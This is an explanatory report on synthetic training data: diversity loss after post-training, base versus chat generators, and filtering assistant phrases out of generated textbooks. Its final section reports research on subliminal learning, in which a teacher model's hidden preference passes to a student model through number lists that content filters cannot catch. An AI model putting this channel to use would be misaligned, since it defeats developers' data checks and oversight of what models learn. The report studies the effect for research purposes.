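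Removing the chat template can make a model that was trained with one less accurate. In the same 3-billion-parameter experiments, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, although the score for writing Python functions rose from 16% to 30%. The model fine-tuned without chat formatting reached 44% on the mathematics test. Some of the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may therefore come from a mismatch between the training format and the prompt. A developer can avoid this mismatch by fine-tuning the generator on plain text.

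### Where the argument is weaker

The effective number of types falls from 3.6 to 1.5 only if the reward scores some sound exercises higher than others. Suppose instead that a checker gives 1 to every solvable problem and 0 to the rest. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for all three sound types, so they keep their original ratio of 4 to 3 to 2. Unsolvable problems fall to 0.2% of the output, and the effective number of types drops to about 2.9, almost entirely because those problems are gone. Since the ratio is fixed, training with this checker also can't make a neglected but correct type more common relative to the other sound types.

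A developer can reach nearly the same distribution without training. Korbak and colleagues note that sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable outputs is another way to approach such a target. A perfect filter applied to the base model's exercises keeps 900 of every 1,000 drafts and again leaves about 2.9 types. In theory, a base model with a reliable checker avoids most of the conflict between diversity and quality, but it has to generate extra drafts to replace the discarded ones. At a yield of 10%, each accepted exercise takes ten drafts on average. The main weakness is the checker, especially when it has to judge an exercise's level rather than an answer.

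Actual training may also narrow a model more than the ideal optimum would. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) observes that developers don't always use a KL penalty, and that models trained on their own samples tend to concentrate on a few kinds of answer anyway. Karouzos and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 as having no KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. With a small β, training then favours whichever reachable model produces more valid answers, even if it covers far fewer kinds of them.

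For some training methods, the optimum itself is narrower. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible actions divided into four blocks, two of which earned equal rewards. Standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept choosing actions from both rewarded blocks, whereas self-distillation settled on the one that the base model already slightly favoured. That block supplied more of the correct answers shown to the copy, so the model came to favour it more and more.

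The share of the lost variety that consists of errors therefore has to be measured, and it appears to depend on the task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute about 38% of the loss on a Python test to narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of instruction following.

The formula has no term for what a student learns, and even a loss of variety among sound problems may not matter to the student. If the student only has to solve level-ground problems, 897 of them per thousand may serve it better than 400. The missing slope problems matter more if the student will face unfamiliar tasks, where the survey by Havrilla and colleagues found diversity most useful.

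### One speaker becomes the default

The same reasoning applies to voice. Suppose a base model would answer a question in a polite assistant's voice 1% of the time, and raters give that voice a reward 1 point higher than any other. With β at 0.25, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 55 to 99, or 36%. With a 2-point advantage, the share rises to 97%. Reward training can thus take a voice the base model already produces, but rarely, and make it the usual one.

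In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a similar picture of post-training as a whole. They treat each training example as evidence about a character called the Assistant. Training shifts weight toward versions of the character that would have given the demonstrated response. When asked for a chapter on friction, the model then produces the chapter that this character would write. Their account also allows that the model can learn new skills in post-training and can fall out of character.

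Researchers disagree about how firmly this default holds. Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the personality part of z hardly depends on the context, so a prompt can change the task but not really the speaker. Marks and colleagues expect the context to keep some influence, because post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the second view, reporting that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default persona. It links that persona to a single direction in a model's internal activations and finds that deliberate prompting, or even an ordinary conversation, can move the model away from it. A chat model prompted with the opening of a textbook might therefore lose some of its assistant voice.

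A base model has no such default, but it can still write as the assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the same internal direction exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. This fits the URIAL result, in which a short prompt was enough to make a base model write like an assistant.

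## Measurements of diversity and quality in matched pairs of models

Theory predicts that post-training narrows a model's output, but how much useful variety is lost has to be measured. Researchers usually compare a base model with the instruction-tuned models made from it, since these share an architecture and most of their training. They give each model the same prompts, draw several outputs for each prompt and score how much the outputs differ. Two large comparisons rank the models in opposite orders, mainly because they treat failed outputs differently.

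### What the scores count

The simplest scores count words. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. "A sledge slides and a sledge stops" has six two-word runs, five of them different, so it scores 5/6. Long texts repeat more runs by chance. Both large comparisons therefore use a corrected version, the expectation-adjusted score

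EAD = U / (V [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]),

where U is the number of different n-grams, T the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average. A reworded problem looks new on this score, as it does on ROUGE-L.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For K outputs with vectors e₁ to e_K, the mean cosine distance is

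D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j).

This measure is 0 if the vectors representing the outputs all point the same way and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues used similarity scores of this kind to compare their generators.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The cosines go into a K-by-K table, every entry is a cosine divided by K, and the eigenvalues λ_i of the table add up to one. The score is

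exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i),

the same formula as for the effective number of exercise types, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. Take four exercises that consist of two unrelated problems, each appearing twice. The Vendi score is 2 and the mean distance is 0.67. If one problem appears three times and the other once, the scores fall to about 1.75 and 0.5. Since both measures start from the same similarities, their agreement is weak confirmation of a result.

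None of these scores depends on whether the text is any good, and a page of forum chatter among the friction exercises would probably raise all of them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose effective semantic diversity, which gives credit only for outputs that pass a quality test:

effective semantic diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / K.

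If 20 of 32 friction exercises are solvable and correctly answered, and those 20 contain 12 different problems, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. Failed drafts stay in the denominator, so a low yield lowers the score. The score also tends to fall as K grows, because later outputs increasingly repeat earlier ones, so comparisons between models are fair only at the same K.

For groups of different sizes, Shypula and colleagues average over pairs of outputs instead. Their main formula counts a valid output paired with an invalid one as different, while the version in an appendix scores that pair as zero. If half of 32 programs failed and the rest were identical, the first formula would give 0.52 and the second 0. The two formulas agree when an analysis covers only valid outputs.

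MAUVE, another common measure, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and so measures likeness to human writing.

### Diversity through the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, and six come from successive training stages of the Think (reasoning) and Instruct versions. The other six are RL-Zero models, which the developers trained by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. The 15 tasks include summaries, school mathematics, Python, story writing and contested questions, usually with about 500 prompts per task. The team sampled 16 outputs per prompt and removed any reasoning traces before scoring.

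Averaged over the tasks, the mean cosine distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, out of a possible 16. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Share kept |
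|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two post-trained versions reach nearly the same result in different ways. Results on individual tasks also differ from the averages. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, preference tuning of the Instruct model restored 21 points of the base model's distance, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

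Post-training reduces diversity in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the mean distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the stories much more varied.

Most of the RL-Zero models, which seem to avoid the loss, gained little ability. On GSM8K they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model with longer training on code improved greatly, solving 66% of the HumanEval problems. Its raw distance on that test was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among correct programs alone, its distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model, so much of the variety it kept came from incorrect programs.

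The same separation is possible for the ordinary chat model. Karouzos and colleagues computed the mean distance over all outputs and over correct ones only. Each cell in the table gives the base model's value first and the final Instruct model's second. MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

| Test | Correct outputs | Distance, all outputs | Distance, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
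| MBPP | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| IFEval | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |

On HumanEval, the lost variety consisted almost entirely of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, almost all of it was variety among acceptable answers. In mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57% to 64% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers. The order of the tests by this share is more reliable than the exact shares. For MBPP they report a share of 38%, but dividing the two drops in the table gives 62% for the Instruct model. They also give two accuracies for the base model on HumanEval, 18% and 1.6%.

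The correct-only distances may understate the base model's valid variety because the team could compute them only for prompts with at least two correct outputs. For a weak model, those are mostly the easy prompts, where correct answers tend to look alike.

Most of these tasks also fix the question and let only the answer vary. Arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K can be solved in few ways, and even the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effective versions. A generator of exercises has to invent the question, and story writing is probably the closest of the 15 tasks to that. On that task, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a chat model acting as judge nevertheless preferred the final Instruct model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

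The sampling settings slightly disadvantaged the base model. The team used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, but the recommended temperature for Olmo 3 Base is 1.0. At its recommended settings, which also exclude more of the unlikely tokens, its mean distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. The true gap in raw diversity is therefore somewhat wider than in the headline figures, though the comparison does not include the base model's accuracy at 1.0. A developer would probably use a higher temperature for the chat model as well.

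Prompting could matter more than temperature. The paper doesn't describe how the team prompted the base model, whether with examples, a document opening or a bare request. An accuracy of 1.6% on HumanEval seems strangely low for a model that gets half of its school mathematics problems right, and formatting failures may explain part of it. If so, some of the raw diversity would come from off-task text.

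With enough attempts, the base model solves about as many problems as the Instruct model on some tests. On MBPP, at least one of the base model's 16 programs worked for 54.0% of the problems, against 53.2% for the Instruct model. On GSM8K the figures were 94.8% and 95.2%. In geometry the Instruct model still solved many more problems, 63.3% against 50.3%. Where the two models score about the same, a developer with a reliable checker can close most of the gap between their first-attempt results by sampling the base model repeatedly.

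Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the reasoning of the Think models and conclude that this doesn't restore the lost diversity. Their scores for summaries of forum posts are an exception. There, the final model's mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's level. But the summaries also got worse, beating the human references only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

### When failed outputs earn no credit

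Shypula and colleagues measured the variety among outputs that a user could keep. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions further trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. These versions included Meta's chat models and the Allen Institute's Tülu models, which start from the same Llama bases.

The 108 programming tasks let the model decide what its program does. Each gives a description of the input, an example and the first lines of a function. The team drew 32 programs per task and ran them on a set of test inputs. A program was valid if it produced a result for every input without an error, and two programs had the same meaning if their results matched on every input. These tasks resemble writing new exercises more than answering a fixed question does, but the test of quality is lenient. A function that only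 returned its input would pass, whereas a physics exercise needs a correct answer to be of any use, even if it reads well.

On this measure, the post-trained models scored an average of 1.34 standard deviations higher than their base models. On embedding distance, which ignores validity, the base models scored 1.53 standard deviations higher. The post-trained models still scored higher on the measure for valid programs when the team required every program to return a list of whole numbers.

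Models trained with reinforcement learning had the advantage because they produced many more valid programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates, with an effect size of 3.12. This analysis of valid programs doesn't include the base models, so it doesn't show whether a base model's valid programs are more varied than a chat model's.

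For the 100 story prompts no program could check validity, so GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI chat model, rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. All ratings run from 0 to 1, and a pair of stories a and b scores

quality(a) × quality(b) × [1 − similarity(a, b)].

Effective diversity counts quality twice, which affects the ranking. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32 and an average dissimilarity of 0.70. Tülu 3 8B, after all three stages of post-training, had 0.91 and 0.25. Tülu's effective diversity was about 0.19, nearly twice the base model's 0.10. But multiplying average quality by average dissimilarity only once gives about 0.22 for both models. Counting quality once better fits a developer who discards bad drafts and pays for more, because halving the share of good drafts doubles that developer's cost rather than quadrupling it.

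Some chat models also scored below their base models on stories. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.06, compared with 0.10 for its base model, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.11, compared with 0.18. At that size, without examples, the Tülu model with only supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at 0.23. The fully trained Tülu model scored 0.16, slightly below the base model.

The prompts may have held the base models back further. For the programming tasks, base and chat models received the same templates, which end with a polite request to implement the function. One template has no examples, so it gives a base model roughly the kind of bare command it handles worst. The other two add the same two worked examples for every task. The first example prints the square of a number, and the second counts how many times a number can be halved before it drops below 1.

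The first example, as printed in the paper, also has a bug. The function takes N but prints the square of n, which would raise an error in Python. The mistake may be only in the paper, because the templates ask for printed results while an appendix describes a program that collects returned ones. Still, a base model imitates its examples closely, and two trivial functions are poor examples for producing varied, working code. The results show how base models perform with a chat-style prompt. Base models might do much better with a long few-shot prompt and changing examples.

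### Model size and failures of sampling

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories. They tested base and instruction-tuned pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", with the base models continuing from those words. A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight features, such as its setting, genre and main character's name. Diversity was the average entropy of the labels, which is highest when the stories are spread evenly over many labels.

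The gap between base and chat models therefore widened with model size. Asking the chat model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, made its output more diverse but didn't close the gap. With several stories per reply, larger Llama chat models were no longer less diverse than smaller ones.

Springer and colleagues link the decline to how closely a model fits its post-training data. In their fine-tuning runs, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and adding post-training examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit a narrow dataset more closely. To counter the decline, they trained models to write a short annotation of topic and content before each document, then prevented fine-tuning from changing how the models choose annotations. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity.

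Their score gives no weight to quality, which helps explain an apparent conflict with Shypula and colleagues, who found that larger models had more effective diversity. On story prompts, the effect size in favour of larger models was 0.53, but on dissimilarity alone the larger models scored slightly lower, by 0.20. A large chat model may therefore write stories that are better but more alike.

Chat models also have trouble producing a requested mix. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it returned 42 in 78% of them. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A every time. But when they asked for the distribution itself in a single reply, it gave the right proportions.

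They scored such failures by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the output to match the target. The average distance over five targets was 0.52 for one-at-a-time sampling and 0.03 for a single reply containing either a list of samples or the probabilities.

The base models did better at sampling, but still not well. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had average errors of about 0.20, compared with 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. All three base models failed on both uneven five-way targets. In the older OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra pretraining on code left Qwen's error roughly unchanged, so longer training in general is an unlikely cause of the larger errors.

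Raising the temperature can't fix this. Jang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of GPT-4o's two most likely answers sometimes differed by 14 or more. A 70/30 split requires a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since sampling divides the difference by the temperature, the temperature would have to be around 17, but the service's maximum is 2.

The tests used numbers, letters and survey answers, but the risk clearly applies to exercises too. If a developer wants 30% of the exercises to involve a slope and puts that percentage into a prompt sent a thousand times, the chat model may leave slopes out of all of them. This is another reason to have the program pick the exercise type at random before each call, or to request exercises in batches.

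### Counting valid, distinct exercises

Suppose a developer sends one fixed prompt for friction exercises to each kind of model. For the base model, 30% of drafts are valid, and the valid ones spread evenly over 200 different problems. For the chat model, 90% are valid, but they spread over only 40 problems. The figures are invented. If a share y of the drafts is valid and the valid ones spread evenly over M problems, the expected number of different valid problems in N drafts is

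M [1 − (1 − y/M)^N].

| Drafts from each model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9 | 21 |
| 100 | 28 | 36 |
| 200 | 52 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 155 | 40 |

At 32 drafts, the number Shypula and colleagues used, the chat model's effective semantic diversity is more than twice the base model's (0.65 against 0.29). The base model overtakes it at about 140 drafts, when the chat model has almost run out of new problems. In practice, a chat model would occasionally produce rarer problems, so its count would keep rising slowly past 40.

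With a fixed budget, the outcome depends on how much of it each check uses. Suppose a developer has 600 units, and each draft takes one unit to write and two to check. That covers 200 drafts from either model, and the base model yields 52 problems to the chat model's 40. But the base model's errors are more frequent and more varied, so its drafts may need a more thorough check. If that check takes five units, the budget covers only 100 base-model drafts, which yield 28 problems to the chat model's 40. With 6,000 units, the base model yields more problems even with the more thorough check, 155 to 40.

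These counts assume a perfect checker. An imperfect checker can be adequate for the chat model but far too weak for the base model. If it accepts every valid exercise and one in ten invalid ones, it will accept 300 valid and 70 invalid exercises from 1,000 base-model drafts, so 19% of the resulting dataset will be wrong. From 1,000 chat-model drafts, it will accept 900 valid and 10 invalid exercises, an error rate of about 1%.

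Varying the prompt helps the chat model more than the base model. If the developer divides the 1,000 drafts evenly among ten separate topics, each with the same numbers of possible problems as before, the chat model produces about 359 different problems and the base model about 279. The base model would need more than 1,400 drafts to match the chat model's total, even if it kept to each topic as well as the chat model does.

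A smaller generator can make each draft cheaper. Shypula and colleagues found that models with around 500 million parameters often produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter. Dividing by parameter count favours small models, since a 70-billion-parameter model must score 140 times as high to tie. The comparison also covers only 32 drafts per prompt, and a tiny model might run out of new programs soon after that.

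The ranking by Shypula and colleagues is the better guide when a developer has many different prompts, takes a few outputs from each and can't discard most of them. Large textbook collections usually fit this description because developers build them from long lists of topics or source documents. Textbook prose is also hard to check automatically, so using a base model would add many errors along with the extra variety.

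The loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured among correct answers matters more when a developer samples the same prompt hundreds of times and can easily test the results, as with short programs or numerical answers. In that case, a base model can make up for its low yield by producing problems that the chat model would rarely write. Neither comparison directly tested a carefully prompted base model with thousands of drafts and a real filter.

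## Assistant wording and hidden traits in data written by chat models

Chat models write most large synthetic textbook collections, so their stock phrases enter the training data unless someone removes them. Greetings and refusals are fairly easy to find and delete, but tone is harder to remove. Some traits may also pass from the generator to the student model without any visible sign in the text.

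### Stock phrases in a benchmark of generated text

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, searched for such phrases in DetectRL, a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text. Its 56,000 machine-written entries include abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews by four chat models. After reading a sample, they wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variants of a phrase. The pattern for stock openings, slightly simplified, was:

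```
Here is | Here are | Here's | Voici un | Sure, here | Sure! here
```

Other patterns covered refusals (such as "just a language model"), phrases that echo the prompt, words that name the task (such as "abstract") and labels for the speakers in a conversation. Each entry counted only once, under the first pattern it matched.

| Pattern | ChatGPT | Claude Instant | PaLM | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
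| Refusal | 6 | 448 | 1,703 | 27 |
| Echo of the prompt | 9 | 79 | 38 | 520 |
| Stock opening | 8 | 13,261 | 1,585 | 1,352 |
| Task word | 264 | 8 | 457 | 91 |
| Speaker label | 0 | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| Share of entries flagged | 2% | 99% | 30% | 14% |

The patterns flagged 20,325 entries, or 36%, as potentially contaminated. This count includes some false positives from the task words, but excluding that whole category would lower the share only to 35%. Stock openings appeared in 94.7% of the Claude texts. A typical one introduced a ten-sentence abstract and repeated the article's title.

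Dingfelder and Riess call these models outdated, so the rates are a poor guide to current generators. The large differences between models are more useful. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) found a similar difference when chat models corrected scanned text. The Llama models almost always put an introduction before the corrected text and a list of changes after it, while the Gemma models mostly returned only the text. Developers therefore have to measure the rate for their own generator and prompt.

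A model trained on such data readily learns the openings. Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on the Claude texts, then put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" in front of 560 texts by people. The detector classified 492 of them as machine-written, while a detector trained on cleaned data misclassified only 16. A student language model would probably learn the openings too, because predicting the text that begins most of its documents lowers its training loss.

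### What pattern matching misses and wrongly flags

The pattern for stock openings would flag "Here is a puzzle that troubled Galileo", which is a good first sentence for a physics chapter. Lists of refusal phrases cause more trouble. The list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) contains "as an ai", "i cannot" and "i do not have", which are reasonable signs of refusal in a chatbot's answers to test questions. In a history textbook, these phrases would flag letters and speeches, and without a check for word boundaries, "as an ai" also matches "as an aid to memory".

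Patterns also miss anything their makers didn't see in the sample, and a new generator may overuse different phrases. They can miss an encouraging tone or an unnecessary closing summary, since these may contain no fixed phrase. They also wouldn't catch ordinary sentences that a model overuses, such as the same opening in hundreds of film reviews.

Deleting a match can also leave unwanted text behind or remove too much. Dingfelder and Riess removed everything from the stock phrase to the next colon or the end of the sentence. If the announced title were "Friction: A Short History", the cut would stop at the colon in the title and leave "A Short History" behind. To find such leftovers, they trained a classifier on uncleaned text and looked for cleaned entries that it still rated as very likely machine-written. To find excessive cuts, they compared each entry's length with that of the matching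 human text. GPT-4.1 mini then repaired the suspect entries. Dingfelder and Riess could not read all the entries themselves and expect some contamination to remain.

Even successful cleaning leaves other traces of the generator. A detector trained on cleaned Claude abstracts still recognised machine-written text of other kinds. Given one machine-written and one human text, it ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 88% for a detector trained on the uncleaned abstracts. The remaining traces may be unrelated to an assistant persona, since vocabulary or sentence length could also reveal that a model wrote the text.

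Filtering out refusals can change which subjects the data cover. With few-shot prompts, PaLM refused 396 of 700 creative-writing tasks, possibly because it treated something in the human examples as harmful. A textbook collection could similarly lose its chapters on poisons or genocide if the generator refuses to write them. The developer can avoid such gaps by resampling those topics or sending them to another generator.

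### Suppression prompts and filters

Many developers try to keep assistant phrases out from the start. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite web pages as encyclopedia articles, which they joined into very long documents for pretraining. In the system message, they told the model to respond directly "without adding additional notes". They ended the rewriting prompt with "Rephrased article:", so the article itself is the natural continuation.

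In their second method, the model receives a page split into a prefix and a suffix and writes the reasoning that connects them. The prompt, which the team took from earlier work, forbids "supporting remarks" and markdown formatting. It also forbids the words "prefix" and "suffix", because the output "will go directly into a computer program". *ParaPO* (2025), a method for making models recite less of their training data, similarly asks for paraphrases "without any additional comments or explanations".

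Such instructions don't always work. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and generated data for post-training, the generator kept producing openings such as "Here's a Reddit-style post" despite explicit instructions not to. The team removed them with pattern matching and then dropped texts that repeated common five-word sequences. Together with filters for length, duplicates and subject, these steps discarded about half of the raw output.

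Other projects barely filter at all. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used a Mistral chat model to write textbooks and removed only documents that were far too short or too long, to avoid "overly sanitizing the data". A greeting in a chapter of normal length would therefore have stayed in.

A language model can serve as a more discriminating filter. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, generated messages from imaginary users, some of which were supposed to include a document such as a student's essay. Sometimes the model that had to write the document refused, and its refusal ended up inside the user's message. The team had Gemini 3.7 Flash look for places where the generator "broke character". The prompt lists four kinds of contamination:

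- refusals in the assistant's voice
- descriptions of itself as an AI
- leaked deliberation about whether to comply
- leftover tags from the generation template

The prompt also lists text that the filter should leave alone, such as a user writing "I can't sleep", complaining about AI disclaimers or sharing a landlord's letter that refuses a request. A list of phrases can't separate these cases from real contamination, because the difference depends on who is speaking. For each suspect message, the filter returns a short verbatim excerpt as evidence, which makes its decisions quick to check. It found 1,240 contaminated messages. The team resampled each one up to three times, repaired 952 and dropped the rest.

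The same filter design would suit textbooks if the list of exceptions were changed. A chapter about chatbots may quote "As an AI language model", and a character in a story may refuse a request. The filter should flag a passage only if the narrator speaks as an AI or addresses the reader as a chat user. Someone would still need to check a sample by hand, because a chat model may classify its own usual tone as normal textbook prose.

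### How wording rules affect a chat model's answers

Telling a model to avoid certain words can make the rest of its text worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for an interview, then repeated each question with one of eight added rules. The rules banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", connecting words such as "however", or one of two combinations of these. GPT-4o rated the unrestricted and restricted answers side by side, giving each a score from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic.

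All seven chat models lost thoroughness, by between 17% and 48% on average. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (35% against 26%), so using a larger model did not prevent the loss. For three families, the team also tested the base model. Each cell gives the average score without and with the rules.

| Family | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.28 → 6.84 (−17%) | 6.01 → 5.33 (−11%) |
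| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.89 → 6.59 (−26%) | 6.36 → 5.88 (−8%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.97 → 4.66 (−48%) | 5.82 → 6.23 (+7%) |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to a narrow set of answer templates. The base-model comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The paper's compliance rates, 94% for Llama and 96% for Qwen, are for chat models. A base model may treat "Do not use any commas" as ordinary document text and keep using commas, in which case its steady score shows only that it ignored the rule. The base-model averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. Banning "the" lowered the Llama base model's score by 23%, while banning both commas and lists raised it by 17%.

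The chat models' restricted answers also lost content. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answers were restricted, rated them 17% less thorough for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each free answer and found only about half of them in the restricted one. Two free answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, so the rules probably account for only part of the missing half.

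The test most relevant to synthetic data banned conversational openers. The team told two chat models not to begin with phrases such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" and to start with the first substantive sentence. Although the rule did not restrict the rest of the answer, Llama's thoroughness fell by 18% and Qwen's by 40%. Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113.

Banning the opener shortens the answer. According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, this happens because the opener triggers the long, structured answer, so banning it prevents that answer. Their own examples fit this poorly. An unrestricted Qwen answer begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", and an unrestricted Llama answer begins with a bold title, so neither had an opener to remove. A simpler possibility is that the models treat a request to skip the pleasantries as a request to be brief.

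A developer who checks restricted chapters on their own could easily overlook the damage. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the eight wording rules seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When it compared them side by side with unrestricted answers, thoroughness dropped by 23%. The rewrites by Kim and colleagues averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages, but their request for an encyclopedia style and their limit of 1,024 tokens could explain the difference even if the ban on notes had no effect.

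It is usually safer to let the model write freely and remove assistant phrases afterwards, with a second pass to rewrite any that a parser leaves in the prose. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested rewriting afterwards with bans on commas and the word "the". When the models followed the rule while answering, Llama kept 49% of its usual length, Mistral 52% and Qwen 13%. When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer to follow the rule, they kept 96%, 91% and 59%. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which may account for some of the improvement. A second pass also roughly doubles the cost.

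Textbook prompts may suffer less than these open questions because they often specify a length and a structure. Short exercises may suffer even less. On the mathematics questions in another test set, wording rules didn't hurt Llama's answers, but Qwen's thoroughness fell by 51%. A sensible precaution is to generate a few dozen items with and without the ban and compare them in pairs.

### Subliminal learning step by step

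Filters and rewriting can only deal with what a reader or a program can detect. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a student model acquired its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers alone, an effect they named subliminal learning in July 2025. The teacher's preference came from a system prompt that the student never saw. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, was then trained on the remaining lists.

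A simplified version of their proof shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between the two movements is

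δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. If δ was a small training step that strengthened a liking for owls, the student's step will usually strengthen it too. When the two models start from different parameters, they have different matrices, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

The proof applies to small training steps and to a teacher whose parameters have changed. The teacher in the owl experiment was only given a prompt, so the proof helps explain the result but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

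Later work found the effect fragile in some settings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that it was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when all of the model's weights were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen chat model named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. Training and testing without a chat template removed the effect, and Llama 3.1 never showed it.

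Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with small base models. A teacher's preference for an animal passed to students through numbers even when they trained every weight. It also passed, much more weakly, between models with different starting parameters. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of Pythia students met this criterion, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

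Their teachers learned the preference through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability. Some transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but having one makes a large difference to the amount.

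Part of the signal was how often the teacher began a list with each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in the larger OLMo models. Similar shuffling tests on chat models had nearly eliminated the effect.

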